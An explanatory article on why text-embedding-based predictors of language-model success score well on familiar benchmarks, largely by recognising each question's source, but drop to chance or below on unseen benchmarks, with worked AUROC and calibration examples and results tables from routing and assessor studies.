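# Why predictors of AI performance built on text embeddings fail on new benchmarks

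## What does a predictor of AI performance do?

A predictor of AI performance is a program that estimates, before an AI model attempts a task, how likely the model is to succeed. Researchers often call the predictor an assessor and the model the subject. Most recent work concerns large language models and questions with a definite right answer, so "success" here means a correct answer. The predictor runs separately from the subject and usually needs far less compute.

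A predictor of AI performance estimates how likely a language model is to answer a question correctly, before the model answers it. For example, the question might be "What date falls 100 days after 14 March 2023?", to which the answer is 22 June. The predictor combines the text of this question with what it has extracted from a record of which of several thousand other questions the model got right. It then outputs a number, such as 0.68, meaning a 68% chance of a correct answer. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) contrasts such predictors, which it calls assessors, with verifiers, which check an answer once it exists. Methods that read a model's confidence from its output also can't predict in advance, because they have to run the model on the question first.

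A model's average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scores 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. That average may help someone choose between two models, but as a predictor it gives every problem the same score of 0.798, from the easiest to the hardest. On AUROC, the usual measure of how well a predictor separates successes from failures (worked through below), a constant prediction scores exactly 0.5, the same as random guessing.

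### Where the idea comes from

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) introduced the assessor in *Training on the Test Set*. An assessor, written $\hat{R}(r \mid \pi, \mu)$, estimates the probability that a system with profile $\pi$ gets result $r$ on a problem with characteristics $\mu$. They argued that testers discard most of the information in their detailed results by averaging them, and proposed using the individual results as training data instead. The title refers to a serious error in machine learning, training a model on the questions meant to test it, but here only the assessor trains on them, not the subject model. They end the abstract by proposing that every deployed AI system come with its own assessor.

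Experiments with language models followed quickly. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes one from 2022 in which a small language model predicted the performance of much larger ones and could screen out almost half of their failures before they ran. Also in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate their own chance of answering a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. According to *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predictors, this early method worked satisfactorily but had difficulty with novel tasks.

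### From a question to a probability

A predictor of this kind converts the text of the question into a list of numbers and passes the list to a classifier, which outputs a probability.

The list of numbers is the text's representation. It is called a text embedding when a program computes it so that texts with similar wording or meaning get similar lists. One of the simplest embeddings uses GloVe, a published table that gives every common word a fixed list of typically 50 to 300 numbers, calculated from which words tend to occur near which others in a very large body of text. "March" and "June" have similar lists because they tend to occur near similar words. To represent a whole question, Zhou and colleagues average the lists for its words. This is quick, but it loses word order, so "Is 14 March after 22 June?" and "Is 22 June after 14 March?" have exactly the same average even though their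 answers differ.

A sentence embedding from a neural encoder keeps more of the text. The encoder processes the whole passage, so a word's contribution depends on the words around it, and it is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. Pacchiardi and colleagues used one such encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, alongside older methods based on single words or short runs of words. An encoder can give the two questions about March and June different lists, but the difference is probably small because both questions are about the order of the same two dates.

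Both kinds of embedding are fixed without using the subject model's results. Fine-tuning a language model, by contrast, can adjust the representation to suit the prediction. Zhou and colleagues took LLaMA-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, added a final layer that outputs a probability of success, and trained it on question texts paired with the subject model's results. This took about 300 hours on a V100 graphics processor for one subject model, compared with 160 seconds on a laptop chip for the GloVe version.

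A predictor can also use demand ratings instead of an embedding. Each rating is a level, normally from 0 to 5, for how much of one ability or kind of knowledge a question requires.

The next step is the classifier, a program that uses labeled examples to derive a rule for assigning labels, or probabilities of labels, to new examples. Here each example is a past question in numerical form, labeled 1 if the subject model answered it correctly and 0 if it did not. The added layer is the classifier in the fine-tuned language model, while a predictor that uses embeddings has a separate program for this step.

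A random forest is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree puts a question through a series of yes-or-no tests on single numbers in the list (such as whether the 41st number is above 0.2) until it reaches a small group of training questions, then returns the share of that group that the subject model got right. The trees differ because each one trains on a random resample of the questions, and each split is chosen from a random selection of the numbers. The forest averages the results of all its trees, so its prediction is always an average of success rates from its training data, however different the new question is from the training questions.

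Nearest-neighbour prediction is even simpler. The program finds the training questions whose embeddings are closest to the new question's, perhaps the ten closest, and counts how many the subject model answered correctly. If the model got seven of the ten right, the prediction is 0.7. The method assumes that questions with similar embeddings are about equally hard for the model.

Most predictors predict the performance of only one subject model, so a new model needs a new training record. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a more general predictor that can cover many models because each training example also includes facts about the subject model, such as its size.

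### Scoring a predictor

A good predictor gives higher scores to the questions that the model will get right than to those it will get wrong. Its scores also work as probabilities, so the model gets about 70% of the questions scored 0.7 right. A predictor can do one of these without the other, so researchers measure them separately. Readers can calculate both measures by hand from the six questions below, which have invented predictions and results.

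| Question | Predicted chance of success | Subject model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The day after 30 April | 0.95 | correct |
| Ten days after 25 May | 0.91 | correct |
| 100 days after 14 March 2023 | 0.68 | wrong |
| Full weeks between two given dates | 0.64 | correct |
| The weekday 1,000 days from a given Monday | 0.25 | wrong |
| A given date converted to the Hebrew calendar | 0.21 | wrong |

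AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but there is no need to draw the curve. The measure equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the success scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of successes} \times \text{number of failures}}$$

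Three successes and three failures make nine pairs of one success and one failure. The successes at 0.95 and 0.91 each score higher than all three failures, which accounts for six pairs. The success at 0.64 scores higher than the failures at 0.25 and 0.21 but lower than the one at 0.68. The success therefore has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores average 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that failures tend to score higher than successes.

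Calibration error asks whether the probabilities match what happens. If a predictor gives 0.7 to a hundred questions, the subject model should get about seventy of them right. The standard version, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the questions into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the actual success rate, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of questions:

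$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{average prediction in } b - \text{success rate in } b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of questions in bin $b$ and $n$ the total. Zhou and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, from 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. The six questions fall into three of these bins, two to a bin. The top pair has an average prediction of 0.93 and a success rate of 1, a gap of 0.07. For the middle pair the figures are 0.66 and 0.5, a gap of 0.16, and for the bottom pair 0.23 and 0, a gap of 0.23. The average of the three gaps is an ECE of about 0.15. (Six questions are far too few for a trustworthy ECE. Real tests use thousands.)

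Halving every prediction keeps the questions in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.89, but the ECE rises to about 0.27 because the predictor now badly underestimates the model's success rate. Suppose instead that all six predictions are replaced with the model's average on these questions, 0.5. They then fall into a single bin whose average prediction equals its success rate, so the ECE is 0, but every pair is a tie, so the AUROC drops to 0.5. This is the benchmark average again, which is perfectly calibrated on these questions but can't pick out failures. It stays calibrated only while the questions stay similar. If the model gets just one of the next six questions right, a constant prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.33.

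AUROC also allows comparisons between predictors for weak and strong models because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, its values for a perfect and for a random predictor do not depend on how often the subject model succeeds. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the subject models' accuracy ranged from 10% to 84%.

### What the probabilities are good for

Routing is the use with the most obvious commercial appeal. A router is a program that chooses which of several models should answer a question, usually by weighing each model's predicted success against its cost. If a cheap model has a 0.95 chance of getting a question right, there is little reason to pay for an expensive one, but at 0.25 there may be. Not every router contains a predictor in the sense used here. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that many pick a model directly, without estimating each model's probability of success.

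An operator can also decline questions that the model is likely to get wrong, or send them to a person. In the toy example, accepting only questions with predictions above 0.9 keeps two, and the model gets both right. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 keeps four, and the model gets three right. *PredictaBoard* scores this trade-off by the share of questions an operator can accept while keeping the error rate among them within a chosen tolerance, such as 5%, 10% or 20%. A strong model with a poor predictor can score lower than a weaker model whose failures are easier to predict.

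A predictor can also forecast a model's accuracy on a batch of new questions before anyone runs the model on them. The forecast is the average of the predictions for the batch. For the six questions, the average prediction is 0.61 and the true accuracy is 0.5, so the forecast is somewhat too high. Calibration matters most for this use, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out in the average.

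Published accuracy figures for predictors can be hard to interpret. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work on demand ratings for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B, and says this extends to unfamiliar tasks. The closest figures in the 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87, from a test on familiar benchmarks. If the 88% comes from there, it isn't the share of predictions that were correct, and it wasn't measured on new tasks. Even a share of correct predictions would need to be compared with a baseline. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions in that study correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have been right just as often.

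### Three kinds of test

How well a predictor scores depends heavily on how the test questions relate to the training questions. Zhou and colleagues ran the same predictors through three tests, which makes the differences easy to see. *Nature* published a later version of their study in 2026. Their 16,108 questions come from 20 benchmarks, which are divided into 63 tasks. MMLU-Pro, for instance, is a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning questions with 14 tasks, including law, history and physics.

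An in-distribution test uses new questions from the same benchmarks as the training questions. Zhou and colleagues split the collection into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. No test question appears in the training data, but if the test part contains an MMLU-Pro law question, the training data will contain hundreds of others.

In a task-held-out test, the researchers withhold whole tasks from the training data and test the predictor on them. They might withhold MMLU-Pro's law questions but keep its history and philosophy questions, which have the same multiple-choice format and come from the same source.

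A benchmark-held-out test removes that help as well, by withholding all of MMLU-Pro at once. Predictors built on embeddings do worst on this test, in some cases worse than chance. Pacchiardi and colleagues set up their own version, training a predictor on MMLU-Pro alone and then testing it on 5,761 questions from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

These distinctions are not always clear-cut. Seven of the 20 benchmarks in Zhou and colleagues' collection have only one task, so withholding the task removes the same questions as withholding the benchmark. The 20 benchmarks also come from only nine papers. The SAT and LSAT questions, for example, count as two benchmarks but both come from AGIEval, a published collection of exam questions, so a predictor tested on the SAT as an unseen benchmark may well have been trained on the LSAT. A company that wants to know whether a model can handle its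 own insurance claims has no such closely related benchmark in the training data, so even the benchmark-held-out test may overstate how well the predictor would work for that company.

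## Why do embedding-based predictors score well on familiar benchmarks?

A predictor can do well on an in-distribution test by estimating how hard each question is for the subject model. It can also do well by recognising which benchmark a question comes from and outputting the model's base rate there, meaning the share of that benchmark's questions the model answers correctly. This second method doesn't require any information about how hard the individual question is, and text embeddings make recognising the benchmark very easy.

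### A predictor that receives only the source

Suppose a subject model correctly answers 90 of the 100 questions in benchmark A and 30 of the 100 in benchmark B. A predictor receives only the benchmark's name, not the question. It outputs 0.9 for every question in A and 0.3 for every question in B.

The model has 120 successes and 80 failures, which make 9,600 pairs of one success and one failure. Ties again count as half:

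| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Higher prediction | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | the success | 6,300 |
| B | A | 30 × 10 = 300 | the failure | 0 |
| A | A | 90 × 10 = 900 | tie | 450 |
| B | B | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | tie | 1,050 |

The credit adds up to 7,800, and 7,800 / 9,600 gives a pooled AUROC of 0.81, calculated over the questions from both benchmarks together. Within each benchmark, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, and the predictor can't distinguish any of the model's ten failures on A from its successes there.

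Calibration doesn't expose the problem either. The model correctly answers 90% of the questions with a prediction of 0.9 and 30% of those with a prediction of 0.3, so the calibration error is 0. If the operator treats predictions above 0.5 as "will succeed", the predictor is right on 160 of the 200 questions, compared with 120 for a program that always predicts success.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula that shows where the 0.81 comes from. That paper groups a model's repeated attempts at the same problem, but the arithmetic works for any grouping, including questions grouped by benchmark:

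$$\text{pooled AUROC} = w \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs in which both questions come from the same benchmark. In the example, it is 3,000 / 9,600, or 0.31. The AUROC within benchmarks is 0.5. Between benchmarks it is 6,300 / 6,600, or 0.95, because a success from A paired with a failure from B is much more common than the reverse. The weighted average is again 0.81.

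The score depends on how far apart the benchmarks' base rates are. With base rates of 70% and 50%, the model's overall accuracy is still 60%, but the same kind of predictor scores only 0.60. With two equal base rates, it scores 0.5. Recognizing the source therefore raises the score most in a collection that mixes very easy and very hard benchmarks.

Adding benchmarks reduces how much the ordering of questions within each one affects the pooled AUROC. With ten benchmarks like A and ten like B, each with its own 100 questions, pairs from the same benchmark make up 3% of the total, down from 31%. A perfect ordering of the questions within every benchmark could then add at most 0.016 to the pooled AUROC through those pairs.

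The same pattern appears in real data, although with finer groups. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tries to predict which runs will fail when AI agents work through tasks in many steps. It includes a "difficulty oracle", a predictor that uses no information from the current run. The oracle's pooled AUROC is 0.945, but its AUROC within each task is exactly 0.5 because all runs of the same task get the same score. More than 99.9% of the pooled pairs compare different combinations of model and task. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examines measures of a model's certainty while it reasons. On average, 99% of its pairs compare attempts at different questions. One measure, the logit gap, is higher for the correct attempt in 80% of those pairs, but in only 58% of pairs from the same question. Its pooled AUROC is 0.799, almost the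 same as the figure for different questions.

These two results don't count against predictors that work from the question alone. Task difficulty is of little use for predicting whether the current run will fail, but it is what a question-level predictor should estimate. The corresponding shortcut for such a predictor is to give every task in a benchmark the same score instead of scoring each task separately.

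### How closely embeddings group questions by source

Whether real predictors can take this shortcut depends on how much information an embedding contains about a prompt's source. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, using two collections that researchers use to train and test routers. Both record how well several models did on each prompt and what each answer cost, which is the kind of data a predictor trains on.

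After the researchers removed duplicates and very long prompts, RouterBench had 34,771 prompts and results for 11 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The prompts come from seven sources: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), GSM8K (school arithmetic in words), ARC (science exams), WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences), MBPP (short Python programs) and MT-Bench (open-ended requests). SPROUT has 43,887 prompts and 13 somewhat newer models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its six sources are GPQA, MATH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, OpenHermes and RAGBench, with tasks ranging from answering graduate science questions to answering from supplied documents.

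The main encoder was GTE-Qwen2-7B-instruct (GTE), which Alibaba adapted from a language model and trained for text similarity and search. Torti and colleagues made five splits of the data, each with 70% of the prompts from every source in a training set and the rest in a test set. For each test prompt, they found the 100 training prompts with the most similar embeddings and counted how many came from the same source as the test prompt.

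On RouterBench, 95.5% of prompts matched, and on SPROUT 97.3% did. Prompts chosen at random would match about 30% and 32% of the time. The result does not depend on one large encoder. With MiniLM, a much smaller one, the shares were still 90.4% and 90.7% on the prompts short enough for it.

Suppose two sources have the base rates of A and B above, and 95.5% of each question's neighbours come from its own source and the rest from the other. If the neighbours are otherwise a random sample, the nearest-neighbour predictor outputs about 0.87 for a question from A and 0.33 for one from B. A predictor that receives only the benchmark's name would output nearly the same values.

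Torti and colleagues trained a logistic classifier, which draws flat boundaries between groups of embeddings, to identify the source of a prompt. It was right for 99.97% of test prompts on RouterBench and 99.91% on SPROUT. A random forest should also separate such distinct groups easily.

### Topic and difficulty within a source

Embeddings also group questions by topic within a source, though less cleanly. To measure this, the researchers used a clustering program to divide each source's embeddings into as many groups as the source has topics, without using the topic labels. They then compared the groups with the labels using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. With GTE, the score was 0.72 for the 57 topics of MMLU, but only 0.33 for the seven topics of MATH and 0.29 for the 14 of MMLU-Pro. With MiniLM, the score for MMLU-Pro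 was 0.51, so how clearly the topics separate depends on the encoder.

Each topic also has its own base rate of correct answers. A model may do well on high-school geography and badly on professional law, and a predictor that recognises the topic can give a different estimate for each without distinguishing hard law questions from easy ones.

Torti and colleagues tested whether embeddings also group questions by difficulty, measured by the share of models that solve each question. For each test question, they took the ten nearest training questions on the same topic (or from the same source, if it had no topic labels) and averaged the gaps in difficulty between the test question and those ten. They then compared this with the average gap for all training questions from the same topic or source.

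On RouterBench, the average gap was 0.257 for the whole group and 0.246 for the neighbours, a reduction of 4%. With 11 models, this is a gap of about 2.8 models between questions picked at random and 2.7 between a question and its neighbours. Once the topic is fixed, the embedding provides almost no information about difficulty on RouterBench. On SPROUT, which has 13 models, the gap fell by 25%, from 0.247 to 0.186, or from about 3.2 models to 2.4.

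The SPROUT figure is evidence that neighbours can carry some information about difficulty, but it is less clear what kind. Torti and colleagues point out that the labelled groups may contain finer, unlabelled groups, each with its own average difficulty. If the embedding separates these finer groups, neighbours will be about equally hard even though nothing in the embedding tracks difficulty itself. Their measure also averages over all the models, so it may miss a question's difficulty for one particular subject model.

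### Routing by source alone

If source recognition explains much of how well embedding-based methods perform in distribution, then a program that uses only the source should perform nearly as well. Torti and colleagues tested this with routers. Their simplest rule looks only at a prompt's source and sends the prompt to whichever model did best on that source in training. A finer version looks only at the source and the topic within it, and picks the model that did best on that topic in training.

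Each router's score is its utility, which is the reward for an answer (usually 1 if correct and 0 if not) minus a penalty times the answer's cost in dollars. With a penalty of 100, an answer that costs a fifth of a cent loses 0.2. The table gives the average over 13 penalties, from 0, where cost doesn't matter, to 500. All the learned routers in the table use GTE embeddings.

| How the router chooses a model | RouterBench | SPROUT |
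|---|---|---|
| One model for everything | 0.6994 | 0.7868 |
| One model per source | 0.7212 | 0.8097 |
| One model per topic within a source | 0.7229 | 0.8122 |
| Avengers-Pro, a router based on clusters | 0.7176 | 0.8138 |
| Small neural network | 0.7245 | 0.8105 |
| Ridge regression | 0.7290 | 0.8179 |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.7282 | 0.8187 |
| Best model for each prompt, in hindsight | 0.9033 | 0.9605 |

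Choosing one model per source beats Avengers-Pro on RouterBench, and choosing one per topic beats the neural network on SPROUT. The best learned routers do only slightly better than both. On SPROUT, the nearest-neighbour router improves on a single model by 0.032, and choosing one model per source gives 0.023 of that gain, or 72%. The proportion on RouterBench is about the same. No method comes close to the best choice in hindsight.

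The lookup works even when the source has to be inferred from the embedding. When Torti and colleagues replaced the true source with the one their classifier inferred, average utility fell by about 0.0001 on each collection. The classifier made more mistakes with topics, identifying 94% correctly on RouterBench and 92% on SPROUT, but average utility still fell by less than 0.0006.

Learned routers use some information beyond the source and topic. The nearest-neighbour router chose a different model from the topic lookup for 29% of RouterBench prompts and 48% of SPROUT prompts. These different choices raised average utility by 0.005 on RouterBench and 0.007 on SPROUT. The gains are small, but on SPROUT they were distinguishable from zero at every penalty.

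This evidence applies only indirectly to predictors, because a router only has to capture the differences between models. When every model fails a question, switching models doesn't help, so a router can ignore that kind of difficulty, but a predictor has to account for it. The gains on RouterBench also come almost entirely from saving money. With the cost penalty at 0, using one model for everything scores 0.792, and the best learned router scores 0.794. SPROUT is more informative. With cost ignored, choosing one model per source raises the average reward from 0.843 to 0.861, and the best learned routers reach 0.867. Source alone therefore accounts for over three-quarters of the improvement in answer quality.

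Larger comparisons of routers give similar evidence. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten routing methods, including a commercial one, using results for 33 models on 21 datasets. When routing among 20 small models of similar size, the leading methods score close to a "Dataset Oracle", which uses the best model for each dataset. The researchers take this as a sign that much of the gain may come from broad distinctions such as mathematics versus code. Replacing the GTE encoder with two much weaker ones made no significant difference to the three methods they tried. This would be expected if the embedding mainly serves to identify the dataset, which even a weak encoder can do.

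The same routers did badly where the right choice of model depends on the individual question. For 410 test questions, at most three of the 20 models had the right answer. On these questions, Avengers, a router based on clusters, reached 24.6% accuracy, and EmbedLLM, which learns its own representations of models and questions, reached 23.2%.

*The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, found that many had nearly the same accuracy, and concluded that routers mainly learn how good each model is on average. It also tested whether better training would help, using a new collection of 300,000 questions. More data, larger encoders and fine-tuning together improved eight routers by an average of only 1.24 percentage points.

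### How much task type accounts for

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, studied this question without training a router or computing embeddings. Lee gave the same 294 questions to 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions covered seven task types: multiple-choice knowledge, school arithmetic, following instructions, extracting data from documents, choosing a software tool, recognising that no tool fits, and programming. Each type had 14 questions in each of three languages, English, Korean and Hindi. Because repeat runs don't always agree, Lee ran everything twice and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times.

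The best single model, Claude Opus 5, answered 245 questions correctly. For 274 questions, at least one of the 14 models was correct. Routing could therefore add at most 29 correct answers, on the questions that Claude Opus 5 got wrong and some other model got right.

Lee then assigned one model to each task type, which brought the total to 266 and captured 21 of the 29 improvable questions. Choosing a model for each combination of task type and language captured two more, while choosing by language alone captured only three in total. Seven of the eight questions that task type alone didn't capture were programming questions, so the need to choose between models within a task type was mostly limited to programming.

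Lee states two limits that keep this result from measuring what a router would gain. Lee chose the best model for each task type on the same questions used to score the choice, and held none out to check it because each combination of task type and language had only 14 questions. The top score among 14 models on 42 questions is partly due to luck. If all the models were equally good and made their errors at random, choosing a different winner for each task type would still appear to beat any single model. The 21 out of 29 is therefore probably too high a forecast for new questions.

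The other limit is that each task type came from a single benchmark, MGSM for arithmetic and LiveCodeBench for programming. A fixed choice per task type is therefore also a fixed choice per benchmark, and it is unclear from the data which one matters. The choice for arithmetic might carry over to questions from other benchmarks if it depends on the task type, but it might not if it depends on something particular to MGSM. Separating the two explanations would take at least two benchmarks for the same task type.

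### Different predictors, similar scores

A predictor can have a higher pooled AUROC than another and still be worse at ranking questions within each benchmark. Take benchmarks A and B again, and suppose a second predictor ranks successes above failures in 70% of pairs, whether or not the two questions come from the same benchmark. Its pooled AUROC is 0.70, below the source-only predictor's 0.81. But within each benchmark it still scores 0.70, while the source-only predictor scores 0.5, so only the second predictor can help an operator find the failures on A. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of this kind of reversal and relates it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Even if the second predictor ranked 81% of pairs correctly, its pooled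 score would only match the source-only predictor's.

Reporting a separate AUROC for each benchmark would distinguish these two predictors, but differences between topics can still raise the AUROC within a benchmark, just as differences between sources raised it across benchmarks. Suppose benchmark A consists of 50 geography questions, all of which the model gets right, and 50 law questions, of which it gets 40 right. A predictor that receives only the topic outputs 1 for geography and 0.8 for law. Of the 900 pairs of a success and a failure within A, 500 match a geography success with a law failure and earn full credit. The other 400 are ties between law questions and earn half credit. The AUROC within A is therefore 700 / 900, or 0.78, even though the predictor can't distinguish the law questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

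A predictor can therefore score well in-distribution by estimating difficulty, by recognising sources and topics, or by any mixture of the two. Torti and colleagues' measurements make it plausible that embedding-based predictors rely mostly on recognition, since embeddings separate sources almost perfectly but capture difficulty only faintly. This may not matter to an operator whose future questions will come from the same sources in the same proportions, because the base rates will still be roughly right. But the training data contain no base rate for questions from a new source.

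## How far does accuracy fall on unseen benchmarks, and how can it fall below chance?

When Zhou and colleagues withheld whole benchmarks from the training data, the average AUROC of their embedding-based predictor fell from 0.805 to 0.480, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Two other predictors, one using demand ratings and the other a fine-tuned language model, also became less accurate but stayed well above 0.5.

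A fall in AUROC to 0.5 would be easy to explain, since a predictor that relies on recognising a question's source has no base rate to output for a new source. A score below 0.5 is harder to explain, because it means that the subject model's failures tend to get higher predictions than its successes. For GPT-4o the AUROC was 0.398, so when a failure was paired with a success, the failure had the higher prediction about 60% of the time. This can happen because the predictor has learned something that is wrong for the new benchmark, or because of how the test combines its results.

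### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues took their benchmarks mainly from papers at the leading 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept a benchmark only if models at the level of GPT-4 scored below 75% on it, its questions had objective answers that a program could check, and any multiple-choice questions had at least four options. They drew up to 500 questions from each of the 63 tasks, 21,996 in all, and then removed about a quarter, leaving 16,108. They removed a question if GPT-4o rated its answer key as wrong or its wording as subjective or ambiguous, or if GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered it correctly. This cleaning probably makes prediction easier than it would be on the raw questions, because mistakes in the answer key create apparent failures that can't be predicted.

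Six of the 15 subject models come from OpenAI, ranging from the old Babbage-002 to o1. Five are LLaMA 3 models from Meta, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The other four are small models that DeepSeek trained to reproduce the abilities of its much larger R1 model. These four, along with o1 and o1-mini, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all the answers, and a manual check of 100 gradings found 98 correct.

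Each subject model has its own set of three predictors. Two are random forests that differ mainly in their input. The demand-based forest receives 19 numbers per question: 18 demand ratings, which GPT-4o assigned using written rubrics, and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The GloVe forest receives the average of the GloVe vectors for the question's words. The third predictor, the fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, processes the full text.

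The researchers used the in-distribution data to choose the settings of all three. For the forests, they chose whether a group must contain at least 2, 50 or 200 training questions before a tree may split it further. With a minimum of 2, a tree can keep splitting until it has isolated single questions. The setting that works best on familiar benchmarks may not work best on new ones, so this choice may cause some of the fall in accuracy on unseen benchmarks.

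### Average scores in the three tests

The table gives the averages over the 15 subject models. Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for calibration error (ECE).

| Predictor | Measure | In-distribution | Task-held-out | Benchmark-held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| GloVe embeddings | AUROC | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | AUROC | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
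| Demand ratings | ECE | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| GloVe embeddings | ECE | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | ECE | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.121 |

These figures come from the March 2025 preprint. In the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for the demand-based predictor, and calibration errors of 0.024 and 0.038 in the two held-out tests. The changes are too small to affect any of the comparisons here.

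On familiar benchmarks, the GloVe predictor is only 0.035 behind the best of the three and takes far less compute to train than the fine-tuned model, so there is little reason to avoid it there. On unseen benchmarks, it is 0.267 behind the demand-based predictor. The demand-based predictor keeps 73% of its in-distribution advantage over chance (0.5), the fine-tuned model keeps 56%, and the GloVe predictor keeps none.

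Withholding tasks from training lowers the GloVe predictor's performance by 0.065, and withholding their whole benchmarks lowers it by another 0.260. Withholding benchmarks removes training questions from the same source as the test question, except for the 1,711 questions (about 11% of the collection) in single-task benchmarks, which have no related tasks to remove. We would expect this pattern from a predictor that relies on recognizing a question's source. It can still make rough predictions from the base rates of other tasks in the same benchmark, as long as those tasks remain in the training data.

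The fine-tuned model has the worst calibration in all three tests, even though its AUROC is far above GloVe's on unseen benchmarks. Its ordering of the questions is still useful on unseen benchmarks, but its probabilities are off by 12 percentage points on average. One likely reason is that its predictions are more extreme. In the in-distribution test, it gave GPT-4o more than a 0.9 chance of success on 8,040 of the 16,108 questions, compared with 5,615 for the demand-based predictor and 3,305 for GloVe. On a new benchmark, a wrong prediction near 1 harms calibration more than a wrong prediction near 0.6. An operator who accepts only questions above 0.9 would therefore need to recheck that threshold before using the fine-tuned predictor on a new source.

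### The strongest subject models have the worst scores

The averages in the table are weighted means, in which each subject model's weight is its accuracy on the collection. A predictor's score for o1, with 84% accuracy, counts about eight times as much as its score for Babbage-002, with 10%. Zhou and colleagues chose this weighting because stronger models are more representative of present and future ones. It matters little for the demand-based and fine-tuned predictors, whose averages on unseen benchmarks change by less than 0.01 without it. But the plain mean for GloVe is 0.52, not 0.48. Whether the GloVe predictor ends just above or just below chance on average therefore depends on the weighting, and the scores for individual models are more informative:

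| Subject model | Accuracy | GloVe, in-distribution | GloVe, benchmark-held-out | Fine-tuned, benchmark-held-out | Demands, benchmark-held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 0.102 | 0.784 | 0.689 | 0.649 | 0.694 |
| Davinci-002 | 0.157 | 0.770 | 0.626 | 0.633 | 0.718 |
| LLaMA 1B | 0.216 | 0.759 | 0.602 | 0.623 | 0.716 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 0.353 | 0.749 | 0.580 | 0.662 | 0.705 |
| LLaMA 3B | 0.378 | 0.782 | 0.618 | 0.687 | 0.778 |
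| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.780 | 0.628 | 0.691 | 0.776 |
| LLaMA 11B | 0.463 | 0.793 | 0.591 | 0.721 | 0.786 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.555 | 0.788 | 0.534 | 0.649 | 0.676 |
| LLaMA 90B | 0.645 | 0.832 | 0.463 | 0.721 | 0.804 |
| LLaMA 405B | 0.683 | 0.831 | 0.389 | 0.712 | 0.818 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 0.698 | 0.796 | 0.461 | 0.673 | 0.691 |
| GPT-4o | 0.713 | 0.852 | 0.398 | 0.740 | 0.826 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 0.748 | 0.799 | 0.426 | 0.696 | 0.703 |
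| o1-mini | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.422 | 0.684 | 0.728 |
| o1 | 0.843 | 0.810 | 0.404 | 0.704 | 0.710 |

On unseen benchmarks, the GloVe predictor scores below 0.5 only for the seven most accurate of the 15 models. For Babbage-002, the weakest model, its score falls by less than 0.1. For GPT-4o, the predictor has its best in-distribution score, 0.852, but its second-worst score on unseen benchmarks. It also scores highest for GPT-4o on the task-held-out test, at 0.789, so that test gives no sign of the drop.

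The fine-tuned predictor's AUROC falls by between 0.11 and 0.18 for every subject model, weak or strong. The demand-based predictor's AUROC falls most for reasoning models. It drops by 0.13 or 0.14 for five of the six, and by at most 0.09 for any non-reasoning model.

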